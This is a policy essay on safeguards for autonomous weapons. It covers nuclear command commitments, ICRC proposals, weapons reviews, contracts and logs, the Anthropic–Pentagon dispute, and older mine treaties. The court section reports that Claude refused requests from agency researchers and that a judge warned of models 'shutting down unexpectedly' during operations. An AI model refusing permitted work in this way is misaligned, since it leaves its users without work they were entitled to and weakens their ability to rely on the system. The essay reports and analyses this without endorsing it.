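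Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in charge. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the annual American defence act made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human actions. A 2023 bill would have gone further by denying federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, though the United States and Russia opposed it.

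None of these commitments is a treaty, and a later government can drop a policy. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither the three-power commitment nor the Lima statement. Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, proposes targeted prohibitions on high-risk uses such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons, because broader regulation faces too many geopolitical obstacles. That is a sensible place to start, but governments with nuclear-armed submarines give up very little by agreeing to it, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would accept limits on weapons they want to use every day.

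The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that advanced systems could inform commanders faster while a human stayed in the loop. Suppose early-warning software never misses an attack and raises one false alarm every ten years, which makes it right on about 99.97% of days. If a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, there will be 100 false alarms for every true one. A president who has ten minutes to decide and hears only that the software is 99.97% accurate still controls the decision, but will badly misjudge the odds that the alarm is real.

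The three-power wording is better because "informing" covers warnings too, but it would still allow an officer merely to read out the software's conclusion. The traditional safeguard is to require two kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radars, to detect an attack independently. Petrov had that check. Software that merges both feeds into a single assessment would remove it, so states could usefully commit to keeping the two sources separate until they reach a person.

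### Weapons that select people

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the first kind, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes barring states from developing or using a weapon that is triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people.

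A tank will usually still be a lawful target when the weapon strikes, but a soldier may have surrendered or collapsed since launch. A rule against machines targeting people would therefore remove the hardest judgments about surrender, wounds and whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting.

The ICRC also considers policing, where force is allowed only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A weapon that fires at anyone who fits a profile would probably violate that rule. The United Nations human rights office warns that such weapons could become easier for armed groups and criminal organisations to get, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

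Under the ban, an army could still attack soldiers with drones that people fly, so it would lose less capability than it first seems. Pilots in Ukraine steer some drones through a long optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. The ban would matter most beyond the reach of a fibre, or when more attackers arrive than the available pilots can handle. It would weaken a platoon holding a long stretch of front at night, for example.

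Stop Killer Robots supports a ban on autonomous systems that target people, but the Geneva text does not include one. Israel told the experts that existing international humanitarian law is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the September session, Bonnie Docherty asked for the prohibitions to cover systems that target people but said this could wait for negotiations.

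The proposed wording leaves some difficult cases. A drone that attacks tanks may lawfully kill the crew, but it could also kill them just after they have climbed out to surrender, because the tank is still there. The rule should also allow software to recognise people in order to spare them. An inspector who finds the category "person" in a drone's code would then have to establish what the drone does when it detects one.

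### What if the machine does better than soldiers?

The best argument against a ban that holds whatever the tests show is that it would forbid even a machine that kills fewer civilians than soldiers do. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 5 protected people in every 100 attacks, and a machine would kill 2. The ban would then lead to 3 more wrongful deaths per 100 attacks, which would be hard to justify to the victims' families. According to Airforce Technology, witnesses told a House of Lords inquiry that autonomous weapons with appropriate controls might reduce civilian casualties. Trabucco and Heller also expect machines to do better than soldiers in some situations.

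This objection applies to the ICRC's argument about risk, which depends partly on what software can recognise. It also applies to the position of Anthropic, an American AI company that refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Varella quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for this, which supports a ban only until they become reliable enough. The reported terms of the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI, a competitor, rule out even fewer uses. They bar OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each target.

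Other reasons for a ban would still apply even if the machines tested well. Cheap drones could lead to more attacks. If soldiers wrongly kill 5 people in 100 attacks and drones wrongly kill 10 in 500, the drones have the lower error rate but wrongly kill twice as many people. The extra attacks would also hit more lawful targets, which might shorten the war, but the lower error rate alone wouldn't show that civilians were safer. Lord Lisvane, who chaired the Lords inquiry, made a similar point when he warned that a machine might press on with an attack that a pilot would break off for fear of being shot down.

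The version that spreads may also be worse than the version that passed the tests, because an armed group that copies a careful army's drone has little reason to keep the software that recognises surrender. The computers are so cheap that a ban would not stop a determined group from building its own weapon, but it would stop states from developing, buying and exporting the finished product. Shany and Shereshevsky object that such weapons leave no room for a change of heart, and that objection doesn't depend on error rates.

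These reasons make the ban worth having, but they do not refute the numerical objection. If systematic comparisons one day showed that machines spared many more people across a whole campaign, not just in each attack, states would have a serious reason to reconsider the ban.

### Objects that are military by nature

The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The weapons would then not have to determine whether soldiers are still using a bus, a hotel or a pickup truck. A drone that targets pickup trucks would break this rule. Using it where farmers drive the same model may already be illegal, since the ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon that civilian vehicles can foreseeably trigger.

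This restriction would hinder an army more than the ban on targeting people, because armies move many of their soldiers and supplies in ordinary vehicles. It could also encourage an enemy to use more ordinary vehicles, which would put civilian drivers in greater danger from piloted drones. The December draft limited use to "military objects", a vaguer phrase, and the experts later removed the limit. China objected to several other limits but was willing to keep a reference to types of target.

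Some difficult judgments remain even here. Armies build armoured ambulances on the same hulls as personnel carriers, so the only visible difference may be a red cross, which mud can cover. A radar is military by nature, but it may also be part of a nuclear warning system. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones reportedly damaged a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir. Those drones did not need to choose a target, but a munition that searches for radars by itself could strike such a site without anyone having considered how a nuclear power would react. A short list of locations that these munitions may not attack would be a simple precaution.

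### Area, time and the number of attacks

Limits on area and time keep the commander's original assessment from going out of date. Suppose one farm truck that resembles the target enters each five square kilometres of the valley every hour. A drone that searches ten square kilometres for two hours would meet four such trucks on average. If the trucks arrive at random, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − *e*⁻⁴, or about 98%. If the drone searches two square kilometres for half an hour, the average falls to 0.2 and the chance to about 18%.

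Limits on area and duration let targets escape. Armies send drones on long searches because they don't know where the enemy is, and a small search area is useless against a missile launcher that moved an hour ago. China argued in September that fixed references to scale, duration and area were too limiting, because different battles need different measures. Israel wanted to present the measures as examples of practical tools, and even the ICRC conceded that the text set no maximum. A state could therefore set a limit of 1,000 square kilometres and a week and still comply with the text.

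The ICRC's own proposal is much stricter, because it would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. That would protect civilians more than any limit set in hours. In practice, it would confine these weapons largely to the open sea, the air above it, and land that civilians have left or that an army has fenced off.

A cap on engagements limits how often a machine can repeat a mistake before someone looks at the results. If a fault makes the software identify every vehicle in a refugee column as a troop carrier, a cap of two stops the attack after two vehicles. If the software's mistakes are independent, the cap reduces harm only by reducing the number of attacks. The cap also gives a commander the chance to notice that the enemy has started to surrender.

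Norway described this in Geneva as a limit on engagements before the weapon needs some kind of reauthorisation. Nigeria called it a concrete and important safeguard, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC also wanted it back in the text. Denmark welcomed its removal. The Convention on Cluster Munitions offers a partial precedent, since it exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition detects and engages a single object.

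A cap on the number of attacks each weapon may make would not limit drones that explode on their first attack, since an army could launch 500 of them. The cap would have to cover all attacks in the operation. But a low cap would be dangerous for a defensive gun, because an enemy could fire eleven missiles at a ship allowed to stop only ten.

### No learning on the way

If a weapon's software changes during a mission, it is no longer the software that was tested. With a ban on learning during missions, the commander does not have to guess whether the weapon still behaves as it did in the tests. The ban also stops an enemy from training the software to make mistakes, for example by repeatedly showing it decoys. Under the ban, the army cannot adapt the weapon within minutes to a new kind of camouflage, but it can still collect the recordings, retrain the software at base and test it again.

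The December draft barred changes to mission parameters, including those made through real-time learning, and Human Rights Watch wanted to keep this bar. Israel proposed forbidding only changes that would violate IHL, arguing that software can make lawful updates within limits that people set beforehand. China feared that the clause would rule out reliable forms of human authorisation. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the paragraph allowed autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had already authorised.

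Türkiye's reading is reasonable for a drone that flies around a storm. But Israel's wording would turn a simple technical rule into a legal judgment that somebody has to make after each update. A better rule would let the machine change its route but not its target types, area, time limit or the confidence it needs before it fires. It should also cover stored memories, because an AI agent that remembers earlier missions can lower its standard of evidence without formal retraining.

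The ICRC's prohibition on unpredictable weapons is broader because it also covers certain swarms, in which many drones each follow simple rules but together behave in ways nobody programmed. A user may only be able to estimate the probabilities of what such a swarm will do. The ICRC doubts that a commander could then direct the attack or limit its effects as the law requires.

How many weapons this would ban depends on what "predict" and "explain" mean. Nobody can fully explain why an image classifier labelled a picture a tank, even if its software never changes, so a strict reading would prohibit most autonomous weapons that use modern cameras. The ICRC asks elsewhere for prediction with "a reasonable degree of certainty", which suggests a looser standard. Testing could show that a fixed classifier fails in fewer than one case in 1,000 under stated conditions, which may be enough to predict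 its effects under those conditions. On this reading, the ban on unpredictable weapons depends on test results, unlike the ban on targeting people.

### Switching itself off

A weapon that deactivates itself does not need software to assess whether its mission still makes sense, when the front may have moved or a ceasefire may have begun while the radio link was down. The ICRC would require a mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation wherever effective human supervision is not feasible, but it adds that fitting one does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. Disabling the charge is usually better than detonating it, because a drone that blows itself up over a market could kill civilians.

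The army loses some weapons that might have found a target later, and an enemy who learns that a lost link triggers deactivation will jam the link. These drawbacks seem acceptable for cheap drones. China preferred to require deactivation features only "as needed", noting that some small systems already deactivate when they lose their connection. Finland pointed out that every weapon passes a point after which people can no longer call it off, but that software on board might still abort the attack. A rule on deactivation should encourage this advantage of autonomy. But it cannot replace a time limit, because the software has to detect that something is wrong. The long record of self-destructing mines is another reason to ask how often such mechanisms fail.

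### A ship at sea and a town

Sari (2026) notes that the Phalanx, a close-in weapon system on American and allied warships, can work without operator input during an engagement. It can be compared with a drone that searches a town for enemy fighters.

| | Ship's gun on the open sea | Drone hunting fighters in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A fast missile | A person |
| Civilians nearby | Usually none | Almost always |
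| Area and time | A few kilometres, while the threat lasts | Several streets, perhaps for hours |
| Human supervision | An operator watches and can stop it | None once the link fails |
| Cost of holding fire | Possibly the ship and its crew | Usually a missed fighter |

The ship's gun meets nearly all the proposed limits, and its targets are incoming missiles, which cannot surrender. The drone breaks the rules on people, objects and the presence of civilians. A smaller search area or a cap of one attack would not make it acceptable, because it could still kill a wounded man in the first street. A high score on surrender tests would not be enough either, because the drone would also have to distinguish a fighter from a shopkeeper with a hunting rifle.

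The limits reduce the danger at sea but do not remove it. In 1996 the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft instead of the practice target it was towing, though both crew members ejected and survived. The limits also have to apply to each use of a weapon and not just to the model, because the same gun in automatic mode beside a busy airport would fail the condition that no civilians be present.

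Armoured vehicles carry a similar defence that detects an incoming rocket and destroys it just before impact. It targets only projectiles, which satisfies the rule on objects, but it may fire on a street full of people. A strict rule on civilian presence would require the crew to switch it off there and accept a greater risk of being killed. States are unlikely to agree to that. A narrow exception for defence against projectiles, with limits on blast and fragments, would be easier to justify than a general exception for towns.

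## Who could make these safeguards binding and keep them working?

A state can limit what its own weapons may target, or require a doubt protocol or a mandatory hand-off, without a treaty, through weapons reviews, national law, purchasing contracts and export conditions. A company that supplies the software can also set limits in its terms of use. In most of these cases, the organisation that wants the weapon also does the checking.

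| Route | Who must comply | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review | States party to Additional Protocol I | The state itself, usually in secret | A breach of the treaty, with no automatic penalty |
| National statute | The government and its forces | Courts, parliament, auditors | Prosecution, a court order or loss of funds |
| Defence directive | The ministry's own staff | The ministry | Discipline, unless the ministry grants a waiver |
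| Procurement contract | The manufacturer | The army's testers | Rejection, repair or damages |
| Export condition | The exporter, and the buyer by promise | The exporting government | Penalties for the exporter, no more deliveries to the buyer |
| Supplier's terms of use | The customer | Often nobody | A lawsuit or the end of the contract |

### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Because of the word "some", a reviewer can approve the truck-hunting drone for an evacuated valley and forbid it everywhere else. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) suggests that reviewers may have to confine an AI system to defence or to predictable surroundings,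 or insist on direct human control. If such conditions are not enough, they can reject the weapon. A state could therefore make pass marks, firing thresholds and hand-offs conditions of approval without any new international law.

Few states seem to carry out these reviews. More than 170 are parties to the Protocol, but Buchan repeats a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The estimate is old, and the real number may be higher because states usually keep reviews secret.

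The United States and Israel review new weapons although neither is a party to Additional Protocol I. The United States does this as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. The ICRC argues that every state must review new weapons because the Geneva Conventions oblige all states to ensure respect for IHL. Buchan agrees but finds this duty narrower than Article 36, because it requires a review only before a weapon is fielded. A state outside the Protocol could therefore wait until the weapon is finished, when changes cost the most.

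The Protocol does not specify who should do the review. A standing committee, a single official, or even a commander with a legal adviser can do it, though Buchan doubts that people in the field could always assess complex AI. No outside body inspects the result. A state that skips the review breaks the treaty, but other states will rarely find out. France has proposed that governments exchange their review procedures, which would show which states have a procedure but not how well any weapon fared in its review.

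Reviewers of a rifle or shell mainly ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it. When an autonomous weapon's software selects the target, they must also ask whether the software can follow the rules on distinction and on people hors de combat. Without a technical explanation, they have little basis for predicting what the drone will do in conditions it wasn't tested in, such as snow. Buchan warns that a good test record without such an explanation may be "more luck than judgement", but this is too pessimistic about the tested conditions, since 3,000 varied surrenders without a failure are unlikely to be luck.

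Buchan would require reviews of some decision-support systems, because a "means of warfare" covers equipment that directly affects an army's ability to attack. By that test, Israel should review Lavender, as well as Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets. Software that only maps terrain would not need a review. The United States, however, reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so software that merely proposes targets could go unreviewed there.

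### Why one review does not suit software

Article 36 reviews apply to "new" weapons, but a drone's software may change every week. Buchan thinks a weapon becomes new again only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but altering defensive cyber software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks would. He therefore rejects continuous review. Australia's defence department, however, plans to review autonomous weapons from the first idea through their years in service.

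The lawyers Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi described a version of lifelong review in 2021. The state would certify a system for a limited set of scenarios, its developers would monitor it in operation, and regulators would reassess it when its behaviour changed. Nobody can foresee every situation, and this approach allows for that. But a dangerous change may kill people before regulators review it. Reviewing in the field is easier to defend for changes that carry little legal risk, such as software learning to aim slightly ahead of a moving truck, than for changes in what the software identifies as a military truck.

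The choice between Buchan's approach and Australia's matters less if the state defines "material" in advance. Its list could include any change to:

- the types of target, the area or the time limit
- the threshold for firing or the criteria for referring a case to a human
- the sensors, the training data or the way engineers compress the software

The state should measure each change against the last version it reviewed, rather than the version just before the change. Suppose an army lowers a drone's firing threshold from 0.99 to 0.91 in eight steps of 0.01. A manufacturer could call each step minor. Together, though, the steps cut the weight given to one wrongful killing from the equivalent of 99 missed targets to about 10.

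If updates came weekly, running 3,000 surrender trials after each one would take 156,000 trials a year for a single situation, which is too many. For small changes, testers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and look only at the cases where they differ. If the new version attacks in nine recordings where the old one held fire, and the reverse never happens, that is strong evidence that the update did harm. If two equally good versions differed on nine recordings, all nine would go against the new one only about once in 512 comparisons. As in any other test, the state should run this check itself and withhold the recordings from the manufacturer.

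### Statutes and the courts

A national statute is harder to undo than a directive because a minister cannot cancel it alone, but it is difficult to get anyone to enforce it. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, and its owners sued. The full federal appeals court in Washington refused to decide the case in 2010 because it would not second-guess the president's decision to attack. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the Vincennes shot down sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. Another appeals court dismissed their case in 1992, holding that American law did not allow such claims over combat.

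A statute that set a standard for surrender tests but left enforcement to victims would probably fail in the United States for the same reasons. Congress's control over spending is a stronger tool. Congress could bar spending on a weapon until a named official certifies that it has passed the tests, and make knowingly false certification a crime. Requiring certification first would also allow disputes over the weapon to arise before anyone has died.

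Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force, but international law has no specific rules on autonomous weapons.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same recognition software to an army and to border police, the Act can cover the police version. Its rules for high-risk systems, which have yet to take effect, require automatic logs, human oversight and reports of serious incidents. They will apply to software that ranks job applicants but not to a drone that chooses whom to kill. The exclusion does not prevent a member state from copying these duties into its own defence law.

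### Contracts and exports

An army that buys a weapon can write the safeguards into the contract. The manufacturer then has to deliver a drone that passes the surrender test, and the army can refuse to pay for one that fails. Under the American False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly uses faked test results to bill the government can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who reports the fraud may receive a share of the money recovered.

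Precise requirements also affect who pays when something goes wrong. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that military manufacturers are not liable for design faults if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that knows its software fails to recognize surrenders in rain therefore has a financial reason to tell the army.

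An army can drop a requirement from a procurement contract as easily as it wrote one in, and no third party can enforce the contract. Procurement requirements work well when the army wants the safeguard and fears that the manufacturer will cut corners, but they do little when the army wants the safeguard gone.

Export conditions let one government influence another's weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty, which has more than 110 parties, obliges an exporting state to assess the risk that a buyer will use arms to commit serious violations of IHL. A party could treat a missing surrender test as part of that risk. It could also make the buyer promise to keep the firing threshold and report any change. If the buyer breaks its promise, the exporter can stop sending spare parts and software. But an exporter will struggle to check the settings of a drone that explodes on its first attack. Neither the United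 States nor Russia is a party to the treaty.

Controls on components are harder to enforce because minicomputers like those in the Zaporizhzhia drones are so small and common that they are easy to resell. Governments can control advanced AI models quickly, but they can also lift those controls quickly. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 and lifted them 18 days later. An exporter can drop a condition requiring surrender tests just as quickly.

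### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for AI's effects on surveillance.

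On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. He signed the designation on 3 March, relying on two laws.

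Two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law at issue concerned sabotage by an adversary, and she found no basis for believing that Anthropic would commit sabotage. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

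On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence the majority relied on included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms. The majority held that this law does not require the supplier to be malicious, while the dissenting judge thought it did. On a similar record, Lin had noted that the refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had helped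 to fix the problem.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The petition was still pending two days later. Morse thought the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Washington ruling stands while the petition is pending. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns contractors that they may have to identify and report any Anthropic products in their government work, and stop using them there if the department tells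 them to (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

### Can a supplier's terms serve as a safeguard?

The California order contains the best evidence on this, and it is discouraging. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The government version included a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The company also could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. If a unit had used Claude to choose targets in breach of the terms, Anthropic might have learned of it from the press. It could then have sued or withheld the next model, but the installed one would have kept working.

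A supplier with more power would create a different problem. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if a contract did work that way, the decision would pass to someone who did not know the target or the battle and had no place in the chain of command. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a serious concern for a model that may refuse a request in the middle of an operation. It does not apply to a safeguard that the army has specified and tested itself,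 because commanders know in advance when the system will hold fire.

A single supplier's refusal also changes little if others accept the work. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. The court rulings affect how many companies will try to set limits. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a filing in which 17 former officials argued that no developer can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

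Since January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has required an "any lawful use" clause in every Defense Department contract for AI services. If Congress made hand-offs compulsory for certain attacks, skipping them would be unlawful, and the clause would no longer permit it. The same limit would then apply to every supplier's contract without any company having to negotiate for it.

Suppliers could contribute information, which is less contentious than a veto. In an email to Michael in January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based his proposals on the company's knowledge of its models' "edge cases, and failure modes". A contract could require every supplier to give the army's testers a list of known failures and to update it with each new model. The Pentagon already tests each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. Anthropic replaces a deployed model with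 a newly trained one instead of patching it, so each replacement is a clear occasion for a new review.

### How safeguards wear away

Suppose the truck-hunting drone enters service with a firing threshold of 0.99 and must refer doubtful cases to an operator. In spring an update trains it to recognise a new enemy truck, but makes it slightly worse at recognising surrender in rain. In June a brigade lowers the threshold to 0.95 for an offensive and forgets to raise it afterwards. By August the army is short of operators, so it switches off referrals at night. In October a minister waives the test of the next version because the front is collapsing. Each decision has a reason, but different people make them, so nobody may notice that the drone no longer works like the one that passed its review.

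Some changes, such as an order to approve every referral within five seconds, do not alter the software. Only a record of how long each review took would reveal them.

Wartime waivers are hard to forbid, because an army may need a new jamming-resistant version of a weapon within days. But a statute could limit each waiver to 90 days, require it to name the rule it suspends and the weapon it covers, and require that a parliamentary committee receive a copy within a week. A renewal would need new reasons. A minister may waive a national test, but not the duty to spare someone who has surrendered, because that duty comes from international law.

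### Locks and records

To make it harder to change the settings unnoticed, engineers can lock them with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The drone checks the signature when it starts and will not arm if anyone has altered the software, the threshold or the referral rules. The army could require two keys to sign changes, one held by the commander responsible for the weapon and the other by a legal adviser. A frontline workshop could still replace a motor or a battery, but not lower the threshold.

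An army that holds both keys can change whatever it likes. The lock only ensures that two identifiable people must take part in the change, which matters most when a tired unit would otherwise change a number on a laptop. A determined workshop might also replace the drone's whole computer, so inspectors should occasionally take drones from storage and compare their software with the approved version.

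Logs show what happened after the drone left storage. They should include the software version, the settings, who launched the drone and for which area, each target the software considered and the probability it assigned, each referral to an operator, and how long the operator took. To reveal tampering, the software computes a short fingerprint from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone edits an old entry, the fingerprints stop matching from that point on. Each day the army would send the latest fingerprint to an auditor outside the ministry, who could not use it to read the log but could later check whether anyone had rewritten the log.

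This method cannot detect an entry that was false from the start or was never made. Many drones also destroy their own records on impact. The army can store these drones' settings and launch orders before take-off and save what they transmit if they have a link. A drone without an antenna leaves almost no record of its flight unless part of it survives, as the module in Zaporizhzhia did.

Logs can also reveal a possible problem when no one knows which attacks were wrong. System B, the more careful of the two systems compared earlier, should hold fire about 11 times in 1,000 engagements. If it does so only three times in the 1,000 engagements after an update, something has probably changed, because chance alone would produce three or fewer only about once in 190 such sets. The cause may be harmless, such as clearer weather or an enemy who has stopped surrendering, but the low count is a reason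 to investigate and takes no extra effort to collect.

### Investigating failures and learning from them

Checking a random sample of attacks would find few of the worst errors. If one attack in 1,000 kills someone who is surrendering, a sample of 100 attacks has less than a 10% chance of including one. A better method is to check all the saved video after the mission with more capable software, which can run slowly and doesn't have to fit on a small drone. The software would flag raised hands, white cloth or people lying still, and investigators would watch the flagged recordings. The software will miss some of the same things the drone missed, so reports from hospitals, journalists and the enemy should also be enough to open an investigation.

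Civil aviation separates investigations that aim to prevent the next accident from proceedings that assign blame, because people talk more freely to an investigator who does not prosecute. Armies could copy this for technical faults, but not completely, because states must investigate suspected war crimes and prosecute those responsible. A promise of confidentiality must not shield an officer who knowingly switched off a safeguard. Investigators should also come from outside the unit and the weapons programme. A 2015 Dutch air strike on Hawija in Iraq killed dozens of civilians, but the Dutch government did not publicly accept responsibility until 2019, after journalists had reported on it.

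Suppose investigators find that the drone killed a surrendering man because his rain cape hid his arms. The army should first stop every drone with that software version from attacking people in rain, since they all share the fault. It should then search its records for similar attacks, which may reveal other victims. Finally, testers should add capes, blankets and loose coats to the list of surrender scenarios, using new recordings each time. The next software version should have to pass these tests.

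### The offices that do the checking

These safeguards depend on officials whose job is to find faults in weapons that their own ministry wants. In the United States, the main independent tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983. The director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary, and by law a large weapons programme cannot move to full production until it has completed realistic tests. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, saying that it duplicated other work. The armed services have their own testers, but they answer to the service that wants the weapon. Cheap drone programmes may also be too small for the law to apply automatically, so the office would have to choose to examine them, with fewer staff.

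In December 2022, Congress wrote a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law to help the armed forces learn from incidents and reduce harm to civilians. The Pentagon later dismissed most of the staff who did this work, which shows that a defense secretary can remove an office's staff even when only Congress can abolish the office.

A legislature that wants these safeguards to last should therefore protect the testing staff as well as the rules. It could set a minimum number of testers in the statute, or give the sealed test records and the daily fingerprints to a national audit office that reports to parliament. A defence minister could not dismiss the auditors, but they would need security clearances and help from engineers, and defence ministries will resist giving them access.

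## Did built-in safeguards work in earlier weapons law, and did they delay a ban?

States have required built-in safeguards in weapons for more than a century, mostly in mines, which explode without anyone choosing the victim. The governments that drew up Hague Convention VIII in October 1907 conceded in its preamble that it was "impossible to forbid" automatic contact mines at sea, but they restricted them anyway, setting a legal minimum in the absence of a ban. Later rules on land mines and cluster munitions offer better evidence on whether such minimums work and whether they hinder stronger rules.

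### Sea mines that had to disarm themselves

Under Article 1 of the convention, an unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so if it misses. The first rule resembles proposals that an autonomous weapon should deactivate itself when nobody can supervise it, because the hour begins when human control ends.

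In other respects, the convention was weak. Powers that lacked such mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and nobody had to test or inspect the result. The rules applied only if every country in a war was a party, so Russia's absence alone kept them from applying in the First World War. The parties had agreed to revisit the question six months before the first seven-year term ended, but that date fell in mid-1916, during the war.

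*1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, an article published by the US Naval War College, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war. The convention also excludes modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or noise. Even so, the article finds that the convention shaped customary law on sea mines. That is an achievement for such a weak text, but it is little evidence of whether the built-in safeguards saved any ships.

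### Thirty days, and one in a thousand

The first CCW protocol on land mines, from 1980, let armies scatter mines from aircraft or artillery if each mine had an "effective" neutralising mechanism or if they recorded where the mines fell. Amended Protocol II, whose full title begins *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), replaced that vague word with two figures for scattered anti-personnel mines:

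- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- No more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days.

So if an army scatters 10,000 mines, 1,000 may still be live after a month and ten after four months. Getting down to ten relies on a back-up called self-deactivation, in which a component the mine needs, such as its battery, runs out for good. If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up has to disable 990 of them.

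Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must meet the same figures unless the army fences, marks and monitors the minefield and clears it before leaving. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need such devices only "to the extent feasible", with no maximum failure rate. States could postpone the figures for older mines until December 2007, but scattered anti-personnel mines had to meet one of the two requirements in the meantime. Belarus claimed this postponement when it joined in 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

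The protocol provides for no inspections and no standard test. Parties report each year on matters such as the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, and they consult one another about problems. A test would be simple. If 3,000 mines lay in a field for 120 days and none still worked, testers could be 95% confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that the design met the stricter figure.

### How the devices performed

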